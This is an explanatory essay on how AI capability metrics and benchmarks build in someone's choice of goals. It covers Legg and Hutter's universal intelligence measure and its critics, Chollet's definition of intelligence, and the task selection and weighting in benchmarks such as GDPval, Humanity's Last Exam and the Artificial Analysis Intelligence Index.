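# AI capability metrics and the choice of goals

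## What does it mean to measure capability relative to a goal?

An AI capability metric is a number for how well an AI system performs. Developers use these metrics to compare and advertise systems and to decide what to build next. Most are goal-relative metrics, which score how well a system achieved a goal that someone set before the test and independently of the system. A chess rating counts wins because the rules of chess make winning the goal. An exam mark counts the answers the examiner wanted. Neither number indicates which goals the system would choose for itself.

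That omission mattered little while people always chose the goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) points out that people now use AI models to help them choose goals as well as reach them. This raises the questions of whether the usual scores hide who set the goal, and whether a test could score goal setting too.

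### Agents, rewards and benchmarks

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2006) define the basic terms in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. The agent is whatever is being tested, such as a program, a robot or an animal. The environment is whatever the agent faces, from a game of tic-tac-toe to a large and complex world. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations back. It also needs a goal, because without one its intelligence would have no observable consequences.

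A test needs some way to give the agent its goal. A designer could build the goal in, but that limits each agent to one goal. A tester could explain the goal in words, but that assumes a command of language that a dog, for example, does not have. Legg and Hutter settled on a reward, a number that arrives with each observation and indicates how good the agent's current situation is. A reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to outcomes. In one of their illustrations, "warm" earns 1, "hot" earns 0.3, and both "cold" and "roasting" earn 0. The agent only tries to collect reward, so whoever writes the reward function in effect decides the agent's goal.

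This puts the goal outside the agent, which Legg and Hutter acknowledged is an imperfect fit. They wrote that reward is an interpretation of the world's state, and that the most accurate framework would have a separate "goal system" to do the interpreting. For convenience, they made the goal system part of the environment. They would not give the agent complete control over it, because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum reward forever, making the score meaningless. Anyone who wants to let a system choose its own goals and then score its success faces the same problem. Their later universal intelligence measure, which averages reward over all computable environments, also keeps the goal outside the agent.

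Even with a fixed reward function, which of two agents is better can depend on how far ahead the judge looks, which the reward function does not specify. Legg and Hutter describe an environment where choosing 1 earns a point and choosing 0 earns nothing. One agent always chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 turns, 1 for the next 4,900, and at random after that. After 100 turns, the random agent has about 50 points and the other has none. After 5,000 turns, the random agent has about 2,500 points and the other has 4,900. In the very long run, both earn the same average per turn.

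Most tests of current AI models are benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's research centre, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that researchers take to represent some task or ability. Each item in a dataset pairs an input, such as a question, with a desired output. The metric is the rule for deciding how far the model's output succeeds, and the score is the resulting number. A benchmark with several tasks also needs a rule for combining their scores, which *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) counts as a separate component. A benchmark's goal lies mainly in its desired outputs, which reflect what somebody wanted the model to produce.

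### Five abilities that scores can run together

Suppose a supervisor asks a research assistant to measure the melting point of a compound to within half a degree. The goal and the standard of success are both explicit, so she only has to meet them. This is goal pursuit, which is what most benchmarks measure.

The next week the supervisor says "see whether this batch is any good" and leaves for a conference. He has a standard in mind but has not stated it. Working out a goal that someone else has set is called goal inference. It has a right answer, at least in principle, so a tester can score it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model receives the goals a person gave to a robot, which are only some of the person's goals, and has to supply the rest.

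A system can be able to pursue a goal when it is spelled out but fail to infer the same goal from a vague request. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, using 120 simulated tasks and varying only the wording of each request. The controller succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction specified every action, object and destination, as in "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl". Success fell to 33.5% when the instruction described only the end state, and to 22.8% when it expressed only an intent, such as "I want to clear the table". The arm was no less able in the last condition, so the drop of about 15 points comes from leaving the goal to be inferred. The controller also failed at most of the fully specified tasks, so a score on vague requests alone would combine failures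 to infer the goal with failures to carry it out. Comparing different wordings of the same task makes it possible to separate the two.

In her second month, the assistant gets a list of six projects and is told to pick one. Choosing among available goals is goal selection. The supervisor may have no favourite, in which case the assistant has no preference to infer, and judging her choice requires some view about what makes a project worth picking.

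The assistant then has a free month, with no list. If she comes up with a project that nobody had suggested to her, that is goal generation, which takes more than naming a topic. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal for a learning machine as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact representation of the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. An assistant who writes "do something on crystals" has at best half of the pair. She must also decide how she will know that she has succeeded. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it represents, generates and pursues its own goals.

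Three weeks into the month, another group publishes her result, and she changes the project or drops it. This is goal revision, and it can follow any of the earlier situations, since both assigned and self-chosen tasks can turn out to be pointless. Aha (2018) notes in *Goal Reasoning* that people routinely revise their goals, suspending one when a supervisor calls and abandoning one that looks unachievable.

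Machines have been able to revise their goals for years, but often they don't generate new ones. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) describes a simulated rescue boat that formulates, selects, defers and drops goals as it works. Waves can wash rescued people off the deck. If the boat delivers fewer people to base than it recorded on board, it adopts the goal of going back to look for the missing people. Rizzo and colleagues call this step goal formulation. But the designers wrote that goal and its trigger in advance, so in the terms used here the boat selects from a list. Aha makes a similar distinction for the extreme case, where a designer supplies a goal for every situation the agent can meet and reasoning about goals is reduced to looking them up.

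Papers use these terms loosely. "Goal discovery" can mean either inferring a goal that someone else already has or generating a new goal, and a good score on either task is weak evidence of ability at the other.

### Who can set a goal

At least four parties can set the goal. A test designer sets one by writing the items and deciding which outputs count as correct. The developer sets goals during training through the reward function and often adds standing rules. The user sets one with each request, and the agent may set its own.

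In practice, most goals come from the first three. Colas and colleagues observe that in standard multi-goal learning, where a machine learns to reach many goals, the experimenter still chooses the goals and supplies the reward for each. Rizzo and colleagues note that an agent's designer typically sets its initial goals. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), prompts, preset objectives and reward functions still drive most of what current systems do.

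The goals an agent sets for itself are often subgoals. A coding assistant that decides to write a test before fixing a bug has set itself a goal, but only to achieve the user's goal. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) makes the same distinction between goals that come from developers' criteria and goals that arise as steps towards a larger one. Setting many subgoals is therefore not evidence that a system can generate its own top-level goal.

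The four parties can also disagree. A developer might train a medical chatbot to please human raters, while its user wants a quick answer and a test's author scores it on agreement with a panel of doctors. The score then measures capability relative to the test author's goal, and it is the same however much or little the user cares about that goal.

Definitions of intelligence also differ on this point. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 and found that many refer to success at some goal. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in your own life, so a test faithful to his definition would have to begin by asking each person what they wanted. The AI researcher Hideyuki Nakashima went further and held that the criteria for acting properly are not available beforehand, so the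 system acquires them as it goes.

### Two systems and a weight

Combining scores is also a choice about goals, and a small invented example is enough to show it. System A scores 0.9 on mathematical proofs and 0.3 on advice to patients. System B scores 0.6 on both. Let *w* be the weight on proofs, between 0 and 1, so that the weight on patient advice is 1 − *w*. Then

A's total = 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.6*w*

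B's total = 0.6*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6

The totals are equal only when *w* = 0.5. Any greater weight on proofs puts A ahead, and any smaller one puts B ahead:

| Weight on proofs | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | tie |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.60 | A |

Nothing about either system changes from row to row. What changes is how much somebody cares about proofs compared with patients.

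Giving the two tasks equal weight amounts to a judgement that they matter equally. *Vote'n'Rank* criticises the plain average for treating tasks of different difficulty and from different fields alike. Equal weighting also depends on how the author divides up the tasks. If the author adds a second set of proofs, on which both systems score as before, A's average rises to 0.7 while B's stays at 0.6, which breaks the tie even though every task still has the same weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses this kind of redundancy and treats the weights as something to design.

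Dropping averages does not remove the choice. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark as an election in which tasks are the voters, models are the candidates, and a rule turns the table of scores into one ranking. Here A scores higher on proofs and B on patient advice, so counting each task as one vote gives a tie. Ranking each system by its worst score puts B first, by 0.6 to 0.3, and a hospital might well want that rule. The problem can also arise within a single task, because each metric applied to a dataset produces its own ranking of the models (*Beyond Arrow*, 2026).

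### Three senses of "hide"

The complaint that metrics hide who chooses the goal can mean three different things. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, so each has to be checked separately against actual metrics.

The choice may go unreported, as it would if the leaderboard in the example above printed the totals without the weights. Eriksson and colleagues found that it is often difficult to trace how, when and by whom benchmark datasets were made. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, recount that OpenAI paid for the creation of a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and that the arrangement stayed secret until the company announced a model with a high score on it. Other evidence is less direct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about half of the articles discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was meant to. *AI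 Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that documentation often leaves the ability under test undefined. These gaps make it harder to see what a test was designed to measure, but they do not show that anyone concealed who made it.

A choice can be fully reported and still be presented as neutral. A leaderboard could publish its equal weights but call the total "general ability", as though the weights reflected no one's priorities. Eriksson and colleagues conclude from about 100 studies that no benchmark is neutral, and Branford and Kraft argue that benchmark datasets are likely to reflect the priorities of the people who create them. Branford and Kraft also argue that benchmarking feeds oppression, but the point here does not depend on that much stronger claim. A choice that reflects priorities can also be a good one. To show that a choice is hidden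 in this sense, a critic needs evidence of how people present and read the score, not just evidence that someone made a choice.

Finally, the test may not measure the ability to choose goals, and disclosing all its tasks, authors and weights would not change that. The omission alone is a minor fault, since a thermometer does not hide the humidity by measuring only temperature. It becomes serious when people read a score for goal pursuit as a score for intelligence or capability as a whole.

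The experiment by Molinaro and colleagues shows how much a success rate can leave out. They adapted a game in which, on each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions to brew and guesses its recipe. The player then takes a surprise test in which the experimenter picks from the same six potions. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model that they ran with minimal reasoning, succeeded on 87% of turns when it chose its own goals, compared with 40% for 175 human players. On the test, GPT-5 fell to 22% and people rose to 64%. In a typical run, GPT-5 had found one easy recipe and brewed it repeatedly, while people had spread their choices across nearly all the potions, failing more often but learning more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70% on its own goals and 99% on the experimenter's, so which of the two models scores higher depends on who sets the goals.

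## Where do the goals come from in universal measures of intelligence?

A universal measure of intelligence is a formula meant to apply to any agent, whether a program, an animal or a person, without favouring one kind of task. The best known comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A formula based on this definition has to specify the goals, which the definition leaves open. In Legg and Hutter's formula, each environment comes with its own goal, and the choice of a reference computer determines how much each goal counts.

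### Building the formula

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment first sends an observation *o* and a reward *r* between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action *a*. This produces a history *o*₁ *r*₁ *a*₁ *o*₂ *r*₂ *a*₂ and so on. The agent, written *π*, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action based on the history so far. The environment, written *μ*, is a similar rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Neither definition restricts how the rule works internally, so *π* could be a simple algorithm or a person pressing buttons.

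As in their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter use the reward to give the agent a goal without building one in or explaining it in words. They compare this to training an animal. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is always to get more treats, but in a broad sense it is whatever trick the trainer decides to reward. Similarly, they describe the agent's goal as "implicitly defined by the environment", and their formula has no separate symbol for it. They note that specifying an environment in full is enough to specify a test.

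The next step is to turn a history into a score. Rewards that continue forever could add up to infinity, so Legg and Hutter first consider discounting, which multiplies a reward *i* turns ahead by *γ*^*i*, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. At *γ* = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten turns ahead and just over 0.004 a hundred turns ahead. They reject discounting because somebody would have to pick *γ*, and because an agent with *γ* = 0.95 plans only about 20 turns ahead. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value *V*(*π*, *μ*) is then the total reward that agent *π* can expect to collect in environment *μ*. The formula still contains somebody's preference between early and late rewards, but that preference is now built into how each environment spreads its rewards over time.

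The measure covers every environment that stays within this cap and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A test-taker asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments count for more, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average.

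To put a number on simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short loop can print it. An irregular string of the same length generally has a high one. The weight of an environment is 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), so each extra bit of program halves it. An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 11 bits gets 1/2,048. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum over all the environments:

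Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue does badly in the others. AIXI gets the highest score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute *K* in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test from the formula and described the task as "not straightforward".

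### A coin game and its reverse

Legg and Hutter illustrate an environment with the Two Coins Game. In each round, two coins are tossed and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess earns $1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is to guess 1 every time.

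Now add a second game, which is the same except that it pays $1 for a wrong guess and nothing for a correct one. Three agents play both. One always guesses 1, another always guesses 0, and the third knows that the coins are fair and learns from what it receives. The learner needs only one round to tell the games apart, because it sees both the coins and the payment. A correct guess that earns nothing, for example, can only come from the reversed game. From then on it guesses 1 in the original game and 0 in the reversed one. Their long-run earnings per round, in dollars, are:

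| Agent | Original game | Reversed game | Average, equal weights | Average, 2/3 on original | Average, 2/3 on reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always guesses 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Learner | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The two fixed agents tie when the games have equal weight. The agent that always guesses 1 scores higher if the original game has two thirds of the weight, and the agent that always guesses 0 scores higher if the reversed game does. A one-bit difference in the length of the games' shortest programs is enough to produce this two-to-one ratio, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

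Strictly speaking, averages per round do not fit the final formula, which caps the total reward at 1. To stay within the cap, the prize could start at 50 cents and halve each round. The fixed agents' scores would still match the table, but the learner's score in the reversed game would fall to 0.625 if it opened with a guess of 1, because half of all the money is at stake in the first round, before it knows which game it is playing.

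The learner has the highest average in all three weightings because it infers what each game rewards and then does it. It never has to judge whether guessing wrong is worth doing. Suppose another agent understood the reversed game perfectly, thought it pointless, and kept naming the most likely number of heads. It would score 0.5 per round, the same as an agent too limited to notice the rewards, so the score cannot distinguish between declining a goal and failing to discover it.

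Agents do choose goals inside these environments, as steps towards reward. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect 16 times the resting rate on the way down. An agent that decides to climb has set itself a subgoal, and its score rises because of the reward that follows. Creativity similarly matters to Legg and Hutter only if it measurably improves performance in some environment.

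A defender of universal intelligence measures could extend them to the choice of final goals by writing an environment that rewards agents for choosing worthwhile ones. But the program for that environment would need a rule for deciding which goals are worthwhile, so the agent would still be working out and satisfying somebody else's rule. The sum over all computable environments would also include some that reward agents for choosing worthless goals.

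### How the reference machine sets the weights

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing this reference machine is much like choosing a programming language. If a language had a built-in command for the reversed coin game, that game would have a very short program and therefore a large weight.

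Switching machines can lengthen the shortest program for anything by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. A few bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. In its list of the measure's properties, *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, but also describes the measure as independent of any subjective criteria. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

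*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how much the choice of machine can affect scores when nothing constrains it. For any given environment, Hibbard constructs a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, which gives it a weight of one half. Every other usable program has to begin with a long string of zeros. With 11 zeros, all the other environments together contribute less than a thousandth to any agent's score. On such a machine built around the reversed coin game with shrinking prizes, the agent that always guesses 0 would score about 0.375 and the agent that always guesses 1 about 0.25, regardless of what either could do in other environments.

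Hibbard points out that on any machine, rigged or not, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance on those at 100 or below almost completely determines an agent's result. Hibbard also questions giving simpler environments more weight. Favoring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, but here they are the questions, and longer ones arguably pose harder problems that should count for more.

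Hutter himself later took the criticism further. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, or to "hell", where it is 0 forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Given an AIXI designed for one machine, they use the same device to find a weighting under which its first move leads to hell, so the supposedly perfect agent scores close to zero. Conversely, any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, comes within a tiny margin of the top score under some weighting. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

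These results prove that bad machines exist, but not that sensible machines disagree much in practice. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind their worst cases should count as unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural machine. They discuss Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, which failed because the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine does not solve the problem either, since somebody then has to choose the standard. When two agents have close scores, their ranking can change without an elaborately rigged machine. If only the two coin games count, one bit in either direction decides which of the fixed agents is ahead.

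### Agents that ignore reward

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, propose a restriction on the machine that would settle the coin example. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and pair each environment with a mirror image in which every reward changes sign. Both members of a pair must have the same complexity on the machine. With a suitable way of encoding histories, they can convert any universal machine into one that meets this requirement. Every program on the new machine starts with one of two equally long keywords, POS to keep its rewards as they are or NEG to flip their signs. Legg and Veness had earlier used a program's first bit in the same way.

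The mirror image of the Two Coins Game fines the player $1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. This is slightly different from paying the player for wrong guesses, but the best and worst guesses are the same. Always guessing 1 earns an average of $0.50 per round in the original game and loses $0.50 in the mirror image, so the average across both games is zero. Always guessing 0 earns $0.25 in the original and loses $0.25 in the mirror image, which also averages zero. The learner earns $0.50 in the original and loses only $0.25 in the mirror image by guessing 0, so it averages a gain of $0.125.

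Alexander and Hutter prove that, on a symmetric machine, any agent whose actions do not depend on reward has an intelligence of exactly zero. This is sensible for an agent that blindly repeats one action, because bad luck in the mirror-image environment cancels its good luck in the original. But an agent that set itself difficult problems and solved them without regard to reward would also score zero. An autotelic agent, which generates its own goals, could score above zero only if reward influenced its actions.

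Agents that consistently seek out punishment get negative scores. Alexander and Hutter consider ignoring the minus sign, since answering every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as answering every question right, and a punishment-seeking agent may want punishment. They treat the two versions as equally valid measures. The signed score measures performance, and the unsigned score measures the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction. Dropping the sign allows for one alternative goal, the exact opposite of the official one. An agent whose goal has nothing to do with reward still scores zero on both measures.

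### Why some weighting is unavoidable

Treating all environments equally does not reliably avoid the problems with weights. It is impossible with infinitely many environments, and with a finite number it can make the measure useless. For example, Hibbard considers finite environments that never return to the same state, and gives equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards.

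Suppose an agent has one turn and two actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. There are four possible environments: neither action gives 1, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. Each action's average reward over the four is 0.5, so the agent's choice makes no difference. Extra turns do not help in Hibbard's setting, because the environments' past behaviour provides no information about their future behaviour. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

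A measure that separates better agents from worse ones therefore has to favour some environments, and with them some goals. This seems a good answer to anyone who objects to Legg and Hutter weighting environments at all. Simplicity is also a better-argued basis for weights than most, and the sum covers every reward rule that meets their conditions, so it would be unfair to accuse them of adopting one favourite goal. Hibbard accepts the need for weights but asks for more care in choosing the machine. He suggests one based on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would favour environments that resemble the physical world.

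Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could even be useful, because it may reflect many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. This position is reasonable, but it replaces a single universal scale with a different measure for each machine, so a score means little unless the machine is named.

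*Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) tries to remove the choice of goals by merging the goal and the environment into a single "task", so that playing chess and playing chess to win are two different tasks. It ranks sets of rules by how many tasks each can be used to complete. Bennett considers this objective because no reference machine mediates between the agent and the world. However, counting tasks gives every task the same weight, which is still a choice of weights.

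### Measures that state the choice openly

Two later definitions keep the weights and state them explicitly. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's capability to achieve goals in environments, relative to stated probability distributions over both. Goertzel wanted to describe humans and practical AI systems more closely, since these combine some generality with specialisation in particular goals and settings. A second version of the measure also accounts for how much computation the agent uses.

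In practice, Goertzel's approach differs from Legg and Hutter's by giving goals their own weights. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the coins and the payment rule together make up one environment. Goertzel's approach would treat the coins as the environment and "guess right" and "guess wrong" as two goals, each with its own probability. Setting these to 2/3 and 1/3 would give the fixed agents the same scores as before, 0.5 and 0.417, but readers could see these probabilities and dispute them. In a later paper, Goertzel says the 2010 definition allows measures of complexity other than Legg and Hutter's and also considers the complexity of the goal. The distribution over goals still comes from outside the agent. If an agent invents a goal that has zero probability in the distribution, achieving it adds nothing to the agent's score.

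In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) disagrees with Legg and Hutter more fundamentally and rejects measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A generally fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not function on the surface of Venus. He argues that intelligence is likewise always relative to some scope of tasks, and he calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective".

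Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills within a scope of tasks. The system practises on a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it has learned. That program is then tested on new situations without the system's help. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain it by programming in the solution or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

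The definition also accounts for how much the test differs from the practice. Chollet takes the shortest program that performs well enough on the test and calculates what fraction of its information is missing from the shortest program that was optimal during practice. If the practice program is already good enough for the test, the fraction is zero and the task involves no generalisation.

Goals enter this definition explicitly in two places. A "subjective" threshold specifies how much skill counts as solving a task, and a value function assigns a number to each level of skill at each task. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest.

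The choice of goals can make a large difference, as one of Chollet's examples suggests. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points. When the goal is the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, going to the farthest point each time. Only the goal has changed, as in the reversed coin game. People would look less capable on a scope that included both goals than on one that included only the shortest route.

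Declaring the scope still leaves a hidden choice of machine, because Chollet's calculations use program lengths on a fixed universal Turing machine and so depend partly on which one is used. The score also leaves out the system's own choice of goals. The definition assumes that the system's goal is to produce skilled programs for whatever task it receives, and Chollet writes that "we do not attempt to model why" it should pursue that goal. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the series that Chollet introduced alongside this definition, withholds a game's objective from the player, but the objective is still fixed in advance.

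## Who chooses the tasks and weights in today's AI benchmarks?

Legg and Hutter's formula averages over infinitely many environments. A benchmark can include only a limited number of tasks, so somebody has to pick them, decide what counts as success and set the weights. AI developers, evaluation companies and research nonprofits now do much of this work. They have chosen tasks by different standards, including how much a job pays, how hard experts find a question, and whether an ability appears in a theory of human intelligence.

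### Paid work

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well AI models do economically valuable work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. OpenAI's model GPT-4o labeled each of an occupation's tasks as digital or not, and the occupation needed a digital share of at least 60%. This left 44 of 831 occupations, and workers in those 44 together earn about $3 trillion a year.

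This standard leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and values work at American prices. The digital requirement leaves out manual jobs. However, wages only determine which occupations are included. The public part of the benchmark has five tasks from each occupation, so every occupation counts equally in the main results.

OpenAI paid professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished human-made product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare a model's product with the human one, without being told which is which, and say which is better. They consider style and appearance as well as correctness, and two graders agree only 71% of the time.

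In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, matching or beating the human on 47.6% of tasks. It stood out for formatting and layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Graders who cared less about appearance might have rated GPT-5 higher. But the fact that a competitor's model scored highest is some evidence that OpenAI did not bias the test towards its own models.

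Patwardhan and colleagues report most of the choices behind GDPval. They explain how they selected occupations, call the benchmark a limited first sample of knowledge work, and do not present it as a neutral measure of general ability. However, GDPval does not test whether a model can choose goals. Each prompt gives the full context of the task, but the researchers acknowledge that real workers often have to figure out what to work on.

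One version of the benchmark used prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to format the product. GPT-5 did worse on these prompts and struggled to work out the missing context. This version tests how well a model infers a goal, since each prompt still starts from a professional's request.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data, built another benchmark of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a measure of how far AI can automate remote work. Four of the paper's authors, including the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also helped write a definition of artificial general intelligence that deliberately avoids using economic value as a standard.

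### Exam questions and human abilities

The Center for AI Safety also hosts Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as designed to be the final closed-ended academic test, meaning one whose answers are fixed in advance. A refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

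In "Humanity's Last Exam," experts decide what is worth asking, and a model succeeds by matching their answers. The name makes the exam sound more universal than it is, so it could mislead people into thinking an academic selection is neutral. The exam also can't test which questions a model would choose to ask, because its closed-ended format requires the examiner to ask them.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into groups using more than a century of test results. They test ten abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning and speed, and each counts for 10% of an "AGI Score". OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025,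 scored 57%.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth. But how much each part of cognition counts still depends on how they divide up the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their ten abilities with an earlier list of 16 broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical and sensory abilities such as smell and touch. They also split storing and retrieving long-term memories into two abilities, which the earlier list counts as one, and combined two kinds of speed that it lists separately.

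Splitting long-term memory into storage and retrieval doubles its weight relative to the other abilities, which lowers GPT-5's total. GPT-5 earned none of the 10 points for storage and 4 of the 10 for retrieval. If the two counted as one ability with a score of 2 out of 10, and all nine abilities had equal weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61% and GPT-4's from 27% to 28%.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The size of GPT-5's lead, however, depends heavily on the weights. It would lead 70% to 0% if only reasoning counted, but the two would tie at 23% if only long-term memory and speed counted.

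The rule for combining the scores can matter even more than the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an extreme weakness in one ability typically impairs a person's overall functioning, and applies the same idea to AI. It replaces the single average with a family of rules that differ in an exponent. The geometric mean, a well-known alternative to the plain average, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. It would give GPT-5 a score of zero, because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage.

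Hendrycks and colleagues state the weights in their definition openly. The risk is that readers take the weights to be as scientific as the theory behind them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory from the weights. Psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, but adapting the tests, weighting the abilities and combining the scores were later choices made for AI, and they require their own disclosure. Saying that a score of 100% "signifies AGI" makes these choices easy to overlook.

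The ten abilities do not include choosing goals. Planning, for example, means finding a sequence of actions that achieves a specific goal. In the fluency tests, the system has to produce many ideas about a topic that the tester supplies. The closest test to goal inference is one of adaptation, in which the system must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its answers.

### Nine tests in one index

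Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, combines other people's benchmarks with its own in its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for version 5.0.1:

| Test | What the model does | Maker | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects lasting several weeks | Artificial Analysis | 15% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows across several apps | Zapier | 5% |
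| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | Surge AI | 5% |
| FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | Cognition | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical work using typed commands | Laude Institute | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work using typed commands | Harbor project | 15% |
| CritPt, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | CritPt project | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | Artificial Analysis | 15% |
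| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | Center for AI Safety | 10% |

Tests made by companies account for 55% of the index, including 30% from Artificial Analysis itself. Zapier sells software for automating office work, and Cognition sells an AI coding agent. Both companies probably know what their customers need, which helps them write realistic tasks but also makes those tasks likely to reflect the markets they serve.

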